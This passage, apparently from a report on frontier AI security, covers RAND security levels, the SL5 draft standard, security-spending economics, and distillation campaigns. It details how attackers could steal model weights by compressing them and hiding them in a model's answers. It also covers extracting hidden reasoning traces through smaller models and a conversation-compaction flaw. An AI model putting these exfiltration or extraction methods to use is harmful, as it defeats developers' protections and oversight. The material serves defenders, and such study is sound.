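The levels are most useful for finding gaps. If a company lacks several SL3 measures and has no equivalents, it probably can't stop a criminal syndicate. A company that has them all has met the minimum set by a group of experts, but it still needs to test whether the defences hold.

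### What each level adds

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Login with a second proof of identity; access limited to what each job needs; access logs; regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; control of copies; physical login keys; outside security reviews; rewards for reporting flaws |
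| SL3 | OC3 | Fewer people with access; software that lets them use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; a programme against insider threats; mock attacks by an elite outside team; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects data during use; vetting of investors; occasional integrity tests of staff; four independent layers |
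| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; software and hardware from in-house or extremely reliable sources; protection for executives and key staff; eight independent layers |

More layers are needed against stronger attackers because they are more likely to know of a flaw that the defender doesn't. If a state had a 20% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would leave it a 4% chance and four layers less than 0.2%. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If the same administrator can switch off all four layers, they give little more protection than one against anyone who steals that administrator's login.

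A company worried about its own employees needs SL3, even if its outside attackers are weak. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats that SL2 has to stop, though it notes that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, so better guards at the company's data centre would not have helped. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

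RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND's researchers thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

They generally advised companies to get one level working well before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should begin the slowest parts of the higher levels early.

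### The SL5 Standard

The requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, cover those slowest parts. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote this preliminary draft, version 0.1, as members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre firms. The draft aims to make SL5 achievable for leading AI companies by 2028 or 2029. By then, a company could switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, but wouldn't be expected to work at that level all the time.

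The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a requirement, often with blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organisation specifies. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise actions that involve the protected models or their encryption keys, and add that at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five levels of staff clearance. A document that adapts the catalogue in this way is called an overlay. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see from it what SL5 changes. NIST is also developing overlays for AI systems.

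The draft contains 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families:

| Family | Controls |
|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 |
| System and services acquisition | 5 |
| System and information integrity | 5 |
| Access control | 4 |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 |
| Personnel security | 3 |
| Configuration management | 1 |
| Identification and authentication | 1 |
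| Program management | 1 |

The building construction rules are in addition to these 43, because the NIST catalogue has no direct equivalent. They draw on US standards for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier shielded against escaping radio signals, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them.

A company that met every requirement in the draft would still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues left out most of the ordinary controls that a high-security organisation also needs, because a company can add those later. It can't add a chip's security features later, because they take years to develop and must be in the design before manufacturing starts. It also can't easily turn an ordinary office into a shielded room or quickly build up a staff of thoroughly vetted people.

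The draft's main example is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more of its models' value from internal use and less from selling access, so it could more easily accept the draft's strictest rule, a network with no outside connections. A company that depends on paying customers could not serve them from that network. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

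The date is a problem too. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, so a company that became ready for SL5 in 2029 could be a year late for the situation the draft describes. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, similarly says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has been automated.

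The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the draft does not settle how much assurance that gives.

### How much protection is worth buying

In 2002 two accounting professors, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offered a way to work out how much to spend on protecting a set of information. Let *v* be the probability of a breach without extra security, *L* the loss if it happens, and *z* the amount spent. *S(z, v)* is the probability of a breach that remains after spending *z*. The expected net benefit is

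[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first term is the expected loss that the spending avoids, and the second is the amount spent. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar would avoid exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The answer depends on how fast spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two kinds of function, in which *α* and *β* measure how well the money works:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β  and  S = v^(αz + 1)

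For both, the best spend is never more than *vL/e*, where *e* is about 2.718. That is about 37% of the expected loss.

The second function shows where the limit comes from. For a given *v*, it equals S = v × e^(−kz), where k = −α ln v, so every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The net benefit is greatest when spending is z = ln(kvL)/k, or zero if that is negative. As a fraction of the expected loss, *vL*, this spending is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. The fraction is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e.

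Suppose a theft has a 20% chance of happening and would cost the company $1 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, so the ceiling on spending is about $74 million. The best amount to spend may be well below that. If protection works very well, a small amount is enough, and if it hardly works, the company should spend nothing.

*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes explicit that *L* in this model is the loss to the firm. But a stolen AI model could also harm many people with no connection to the firm. If the total loss to society is $10 billion, the ceiling rises to about $736 million.

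When everyone's losses are counted, the right amount to spend may rise less than the ceiling does. Suppose every $74 million spent removes 63% of the remaining risk. The company's own best spend then equals its ceiling of $74 million, which cuts the risk from 20% to about 7.4%. If everyone's losses are counted, it should spend about $243 million, which cuts the risk to 0.7%. The additional $169 million would avoid about $662 million in expected losses, but only $66 million of those would be the company's own. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little, even if its calculations are correct.

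The 37% limit is less general than people often assume. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) points to a paper by Jan Willemson, who constructed an example that satisfied Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which the best amount to spend was up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, the figure could approach 100%.

In the example above, suppose every $19 million spent removed two percentage points of the original 20% risk, so that $190 million removed all of it. Each $19 million would avoid $20 million in expected losses, so the company should spend the whole $190 million, or 95% of the expected loss. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a paper about a tool for planning security budgets, cites a later proof that the limit holds if the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the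 remaining risk than the dollar before it. Secure buildings may not fit this pattern, because a half-finished shielded room provides almost no protection.

Gordon and Loeb also treated the threat as fixed, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out. Real attackers decide how much effort a target is worth. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who makes this decision, and finds that the defender may be right to spend up to the entire loss, *L*. In the example, that would be $1 billion instead of $74 million. A company that faces a determined thief should therefore not use the 37% figure to reject a security budget.

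Gordon and Loeb's second function can give the opposite result. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes that, with this function, protection becomes extremely expensive as *v* approaches one. If an attacker is almost certain to get in and money barely changes that, the best amount to spend is zero. The dispute over SL5 is mainly about whether this is true of a top-priority state operation.

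### Whether any company can keep a model from a determined state

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, makes the case for trying in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The paper proposes a two- to three-year US government programme because the market will not produce enough security by itself. Companies bear only part of the harm from theft or sabotage, as in the $10 billion example. They also compete so closely that a company would fall behind if it spent heavily on security and its rivals did not.

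The programme would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities, which could run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the US national laboratories. Every quarter, American intelligence and military hackers would test important AI systems by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' logins.

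Some security specialists think that no amount of money would protect a file in daily use from a state that made stealing it one of its top few operations, and that the only sure defence would be not to create the file. They expect that such a state would obtain the file within a couple of years. It could combine hacking with bribery, tampered equipment and methods that are not publicly known.

These sceptics also doubt that companies would accept the necessary restrictions. They expect companies to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's list for SL5 partly supports this worry, since it requires both a completely isolated network and strict limits on that network's external connections.

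Nobody has built an SL5 facility, so neither side has test results to cite. The historical record favours the sceptics: RAND's examples of serious breaches include several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. But the weights of a leading model are so large that a physical limit on outgoing data could stop even an intruder already inside the network from stealing them. Weights are therefore a better candidate for protection from a state than a training method that a researcher can memorise.

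Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success. An advocate of SL5 might be satisfied if a top-priority operation had an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of a theft over five years would be between 23% and 43%. That might be acceptable for weights that will be outdated in two years, but it would not be acceptable for detailed instructions for making a pathogen, which could still be dangerous decades later.

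Security on this scale would also slow research down. Thiergart said that AI companies would lose a prohibitive amount of productivity if they divided up information as strictly as US secret programmes do. Government clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about one of the most disruptive measures, cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Some insisted on it, while others thought it unnecessary or unworkable.

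Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by confining the strictest rules to the machines that hold the weights and letting researchers and AI systems try out new code more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Even so, training one model across several sites might become impossible, because large data transfers between them would require encrypted physical media.

The cost of these delays counts toward *z*, along with the cost of guards and buildings. If a company that spends $10 billion a year on research lost a tenth of its output to security rules, it would lose $1 billion a year. That is more than the Gordon–Loeb ceiling for a theft that would cost society $10 billion, so SL5 makes sense only if the potential harm is much larger or the 37% limit doesn't apply.

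Nevo's answer is to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, which need not slow anyone down in the meantime. This is sensible, but a company would have to decide to slow down just when its models had become most valuable and its rivals were closest behind. A thief could also take the weights before the company acted, or during the six months it needed to switch SL5 on. Committing in advance to act on a specific test result would help with the first problem. So would incentives, such as the cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations that Thiergart suggested offering to companies that reach a given level.

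The pilot facilities would provide the first direct evidence of whether SL5 is achievable, so they are worth building even if you doubt that it is. If government hackers got the weights out of a pilot within a month, the full-scale version would need a different design or should not go ahead. If they failed, the case for the larger investment would be stronger, though a foreign state with more time might still succeed. Until such evidence exists, a company whose model has to withstand OC5 has no proven set of measures to use, so it has to either plan for the model to be stolen or wait to train it.

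## Protecting model weights

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but at least one earlier incident arguably counts. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, announced that intruders had broken into its code repositories, and its image-generating models soon appeared on file-sharing networks. The announcement mentioned software and source code but not weights, so it is debatable whether this was a confirmed theft of weights.

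Two better-known leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately, so stronger security on the developers' servers would not have prevented them. In early 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for it, and within about a week somebody posted the files online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

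The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and Prime Intellect add no clear theft of weights to this list. Judging by these few cases, a developer has at least as much reason to worry about authorised recipients as about hackers. Where possible, it should let outsiders use a running model instead of sending them the weights.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

A company has to know where its copies of the model weights are before it can remove any. A useful register gives each copy's location and format, the person responsible for it and the date for deleting it. It should cover backups, compressed versions and versions adapted for particular customers. Searching for unusually large files and logging every program that reads a large part of the weights is better than searching by file name, which will miss a copy that somebody has renamed or converted.

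Deleting spare copies gets harder once a model is on sale. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that during training the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters of machines. The finished model sits unchanged in the memory of many machines, often in rented data centres, for as long as the service runs, so a thief can take it in pieces over several months and the pieces will still fit together. If customer demand keeps 300 groups of machines busy, the company needs 300 copies, but it can keep them at a few sites with a few data-centre owners.

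Most access to model weights comes from programs that load the model onto chips, test it, convert it or back it up. Each program should have its own short-lived login that allows only what its job requires. The storage system can also refuse to release weights to any program without an approved cryptographic signature. Researchers can submit experiments and get back results without handling the weights themselves.

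These restrictions stop a thief with an ordinary employee's password. They fail if the thief takes over the administrator account that sets the permissions, or a program that has to read the weights. The servers that run the model for customers are the hardest to protect this way, because they need the weights to produce any output.

### Limiting the data that leaves

Defenders can cap how many bytes a machine holding model weights sends out each day, in case an intruder already controls it. This is practical for language models because their answers contain far less data than their weights.

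The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. An intruder who sends out only 10 gigabytes a day to avoid notice needs 200 days to copy them. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 first reduces them to 125 gigabytes and the copying time to 12.5 days. If the defenders have a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, the intruder has about a 13% chance of copying the full file undetected and an 88% chance with the compressed one.

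The cap on outgoing data has to be enforced by a separate device that the intruder cannot reprogram, and it has to cover every connection, including those for backups and maintenance. It has to apply to the whole service as well as to each machine, because an intruder who controls ten machines can take a different tenth of the weights from each. A network cap does not prevent someone from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

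Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a theft from a service roughly like GPT-4's. Their intruder controls the machine but cannot plug anything into it, and the defenders inspect all outgoing traffic. The weights therefore have to leave hidden inside ordinary-looking answers to fake customers. The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

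Here *M* is the model's size in bits and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defenders have a chance *p* of noticing each day, the intruder's chance of finishing is (1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They allowed the thief up to 200,000 fake accounts, or 0.2% of the service's users, and up to a tenth of each answer for hidden data. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

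| What each user receives in a day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the text-only thief's chance of finishing from about 0.2% to 83%.

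Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps the daily chance of detection the same however much the thief sends. A thief who moved terabytes in an afternoon would surely be easier to notice, so the shortest times are not forecasts. The difference between the rows is more reliable. A company that offers speech or video can use separate machines to produce the sound and pictures, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text and can have a narrower connection.

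### How small a stolen model can be

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly to a half or a quarter of their original size. Thieves can compress a model further because they can spend time and money repairing it afterward, while a company needs the compressed model to work immediately.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small public models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest match from a short list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To repair the damage, they trained the smaller model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training, and the larger one on 50 million.

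The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%. The last column applies each ratio to the 2-terabyte example above.

| Model (original score) | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Score after repair | Days at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5) | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 25 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5) | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 14 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5) | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 7 |
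| Qwen2-7B (70.5) | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 38 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5) | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 28 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5) | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 19 |

A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same repair training as the smaller model, so the smaller model's ability came from its compressed weights, not the repair training. Compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits with an existing method, designed for running models efficiently, reduced its score to chance.

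The often-quoted ratio of 16 comes from that 1.15-bit result, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a reduction of about 14 times. If a company already stores its model at 8 bits per parameter, a thief can shrink it by only about 7 times. The larger model also lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, which most people would not consider minor. It received a twentieth of the repair training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its size or the shorter training caused the loss.

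Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress better. They shrank Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 160 with little change in the values of its weights, but they did not run the shrunken model to see whether it still worked. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage to harder skills, such as writing a long program. A defender setting a limit on outgoing data should plan for compression of at least 10 times and regard 100 times as possible but undemonstrated.

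### Three ways to make a stolen copy less useful

Brown and colleagues also retrained a model so that its weights followed fewer patterns, which makes them harder to compress. This would add only 3 to 10% to the time a thief needs, or about a day at most in the 12.5-day example.

A second idea, first proposed by Buck Shlegeris in 2023, is to keep altering the weights without changing what the model does. Part of a language model uses two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, only through their product. The defender can multiply one table by a matrix *O* and the other by a matrix that cancels it:

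(O^(−T) W_Q)^T (O W_K) = W_Q^T W_K

One defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so pieces that a thief copied on different days no longer match. But the product of the weight matrices stays the same, and the thief can use it to line the pieces up again. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and got the recovered layer working inside a smaller model after a few dozen training steps. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

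They favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. The defender could give each data centre a differently marked copy, then read the label on a stolen copy to learn where it came from. In their test, adding the label took a tenth of a second, and all 128 of its bits survived further training on 1.2 million tokens.

That test was mild compared with the compression attack in the same paper, which discarded most of the information in the weights and then used about 800 times as much training to repair the model. Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark is still easy enough to be worth adding, but it helps only after the theft and only if the defender can examine the stolen weights.

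### Checking answers for hidden weights

In the GPT-4 example, the service's honest users would together receive about 3 terabytes of text a day, almost as much data as the model contains. A cap on total output therefore cannot protect the weights unless something also stops a thief from hiding them in the answers.

A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and the software picks one at random. An intruder who controls the machine can instead choose the words deliberately, so that they encode part of the weights. The text would still look normal to a reader. Brown and colleagues cite work that hid up to five bits in each word, which amounts to choosing among 32 alternatives. At that rate, sending the compressed 125-gigabyte file would take 200 billion words.

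A defender can check for messages hidden in a model's choice of words. It fixes the random numbers used to choose the words in advance, then has a second machine repeat some of the calculations to see whether the words match. An intruder who chose different words to carry a message would cause mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues studied this approach, called inference verification, in 2025, assuming that the defender also limits outgoing data.

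However, even machines that haven't been tampered with can produce different outputs, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. The checker therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and an intruder can hide data among them. If checking cut the hidden data to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, the 12.5-day theft would take more than three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

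The second machine needs its own administrator login and either its own copy of the weights or a trusted way to use them, so that it stays out of the intruder's reach.

### Encrypting weights in use

Encrypting the weights on a disk protects them if somebody steals the disk. But chips cannot run a large model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the machine decrypts the weights when it loads them. Confidential computing then protects them in an enclave, a sealed area created by the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Before the owner of the weights sends the decryption key, the hardware provides a signed statement of what software is running in the enclave, which is called attestation. If the statement doesn't match what the owner expects, the owner withholds the key.

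An administrator at a cloud company, or a hacker with that administrator's login, can then no longer simply copy the weights from memory. Jain and colleagues describe how this protection works on Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of Nvidia's AI chips. Data also stays encrypted as it travels between the server's main processor and the AI chips, and between AI chips in the same protected group.

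However, the weights are not encrypted inside an AI chip's memory, because the chip uses them so often that decrypting them each time would be far too slow. The chip restricts which programs can read them, but someone who attaches a probe to the hardware or bypasses the chip's built-in software may be able to do so. One unprotected machine in the group also breaks the protection for the rest. According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing adds about 10 to 20% to response times, and most AI services still run without it.

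The AI chip's security also depends on the server's main processor. In October 2025 academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, named after "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave. With physical access to a server, they read the traffic between its main processor and memory and recovered keys used for attestation. Even if the AI chip has no flaw, a thief with such keys can make an unprotected machine appear protected and trick the owner into sending it the weights, which the thief can then read.

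Because the attack requires physical access to the hardware, confidential computing is still useful against remote hackers, but it is a weaker defence against the building's owner or a state that can send someone inside.

*CloakLM* is a partial software defense. It scatters the weights across memory, so someone who captures the raw contents gets them out of order, without the map needed to reassemble them. In tests, public models protected this way ran at nearly normal speed. However, an intruder who controls the operating system can still read the map. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret from everyone.

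### Sealed modules and guarded buildings

A more ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and protects them while the model runs. In one plausible design, the weights would enter encrypted, every calculation that needs them would happen inside a sealed case, and only the model's answers would leave, through a deliberately slow connection. Sensors would trigger the erasure of the decryption keys if anyone opened the case.

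In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere ranked possible work on AI security. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a secure weight module eighth, but neither was among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective. Three of the authors work for a company that sells security testing and auditing, though their disclosed interests are more relevant to the recommendations on those services than to those on sealed hardware.

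This is hard to do at scale. A trillion-parameter model needs several AI chips working together, so either one case would have to hold them all, with their power and cooling, or the cables between cases would need protection too. Engineers would also have to replace broken parts without giving a thief a way in. If someone found a design flaw after a company had bought thousands of modules, the company might have to replace them all.

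Whatever hardware a company chooses, it needs a secure building. Guards, cameras and locked cages keep strangers away from the machines, and searches at the exit make it harder to leave with a drive. Encrypting every drive and destroying it on site when it wears out prevents a thief from recovering weights from discarded drives. Blocking unused ports stops a visitor from plugging in a device. These measures have known weaknesses. A technician with a good reason to open a machine can tamper with it, and a supplier can deliver one that somebody has already tampered with. Guards therefore also need to check equipment when it arrives.

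### Copying a model through its answers

A company can protect its weights perfectly and still lose some of their value through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Someone asks a strong model, the teacher, millions of questions, then trains a weaker model, the student, to answer in the same way. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival needs only a customer's access to do it with a competitor's model.

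On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

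The agencies wrote in their warning that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, several months after DeepSeek released R1. The original R1 therefore cannot have been trained using every model on the list, though later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy.

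According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In another case, Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). That is fewer than six requests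 a day from each account, which a limit on individual accounts would not have caught.

The table lists the agencies' main countermeasures and how each might fail. For several countermeasures, it uses the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Countermeasure | What the provider does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Looks for accounts that never rest, new subscriptions that hit their limits at once, and groups of accounts that act together | Large business customers can show some of the same signs |
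| Identity checks | Makes customers prove who they are | A distiller can use accounts belonging to real people |
| Altered answers | Shows less reasoning, varies the style, or switches suspects to a weaker model without telling them | Distillers test for changes, and honest customers under suspicion get worse answers |
| Differential privacy | Adds controlled noise to outputs so that they are harder to learn from | The answers can become less accurate and useful for everyone |
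| Shared warnings | Exchanges network addresses and timing patterns with other companies | A distiller can change routes before the warning arrives |

Secretly altering answers could also spoil safety tests, because an evaluator who sends thousands of questions may look like a distiller. If the provider secretly switched that evaluator to a weaker model, the results would make the original model seem safer than it is. The agencies therefore advised providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

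None of these measures works well against buyers of second-hand conversations, because the provider sees only normal customers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

The most prominent replies to the agencies came from the Chinese government. According to the Associated Press (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Moonshot had already denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. The ministry's argument that distillation is common is a defence of the practice, but not a response to the allegations about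 fraudulent accounts.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning traces are better training material than the answers alone, because they show false starts and corrections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide them from users. But to save computation, their services have sent an encrypted version to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request.

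In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen and three other organisations reported a way round this, described in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. They gave the encrypted reasoning to a smaller model from the same company, which was more likely to repeat it. The company's own service decrypted the text, so the researchers did not have to break the encryption. All three companies changed their systems in response.

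OpenAI's fix left a gap, which the security firm Xint disclosed in October 2026. Xint had obtained model reasoning through a feature that shortens long conversations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. It had the advanced GPT-5.6 Sol produce some reasoning, used the feature to pack it into an encrypted summary, and got two older models to repeat it word for word. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not report training a model on the extracted reasoning, so its work doesn't show how much a rival would gain from it.

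Outsiders had already tried something similar. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign that sent 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, though it did not say how many succeeded. In November, OpenAI reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that its new defences had cut the average success rate of one kind of attack from 54.0% to 0.2%. If each July request had been one such attack, about 32 would have succeeded with the new defences, instead of 8,640 without them. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and defences that work against known attacks can miss new ones, as the August fix showed.

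### How much ability transfers, and whether taking it is theft

A model distilled from another is usually weaker than the original. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused foreign companies of large distillation campaigns but said that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In Axios' summary of the memo, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the copies only appear to match American models, at a fraction of the cost. A rival that distils a model still needs its own base model, chips and engineers.

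OpenAI tried to measure how much the hidden reasoning helps a student model learn. It trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to reduce what a distiller gains, but how much depends on how the student is trained and used, so a developer cannot assume that a rival will learn little from its visible answers.

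It is also hard to tell how much a finished model learned from a particular teacher model. Using 90 questions, the Tübingen team gave several public models the opening words of hidden reasoning from American models. Kimi K3 in particular often continued in a way strikingly similar to Claude, while a DeepSeek model and an American one did not show the same resemblance. The researchers warned that this "cannot causally establish distillation".

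Critics of the word "theft" point out that the teacher model's owner loses no file and is often paid for the answers. American companies have also learned from other people's work. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended distillation as an important part of open-source AI. Developers that trained their models on pirated books are in a weak position to complain when others learn from those models without permission.

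Others think the scale and deception make this kind of distillation theft. A distiller can benefit from someone else's expensive research, then release a model without the original's safeguards. OpenAI warns that even harmless programming answers might teach a student model skills useful for cyberattacks.

How to classify distillation depends on what the distiller did. Training on answers that a customer openly bought is closer to a breach of contract, if the terms forbid it, and Anthropic's February complaint was partly that the companies had broken its terms of service. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is fraud, whatever the answers are for. Extracting reasoning that the provider deliberately hid comes closest to stealing a secret. None of these is a theft of weights, and a company that describes them all that way may spend money on securing its weights when it needs better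 checks on its customers.

Even good checks only make distillation slower and more expensive, because a useful model has to answer questions and people can train another model on the answers. A developer that considers a model too dangerous for anyone to copy, even in part, would have to restrict it to a few trusted users or not offer it at all.

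## Limiting what employees, contractors and suppliers can reach

A cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of model weights by months, but it barely slows the theft of a training method. A two-page description of a method is about 5 kilobytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, the rate in the earlier weights example, it would leave the network in less than a tenth of a second. An employee who understands the method can also explain it to someone in person, without using the network.

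Methods also exist in more places than weights do, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that isolating methods completely might be impossible. A company therefore has to reduce the number of people who know a method and places that store it, then protect those that remain.

### How outsiders get hold of a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists for their RAND study, published in July 2026. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Of the 20 specialists, four were security engineers, four led security teams, three knew hardware security, and three knew how spies recruit and manipulate people. Only one was an AI researcher, so the study is better evidence about how thieves work than about what AI researchers need to do their jobs.

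The specialists judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find levels of protection that were too weak or too strong. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains a guide to compartmentalisation, so they can't see how far the specialists' ratings differed.

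The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories:

| Category | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not yet repaired |
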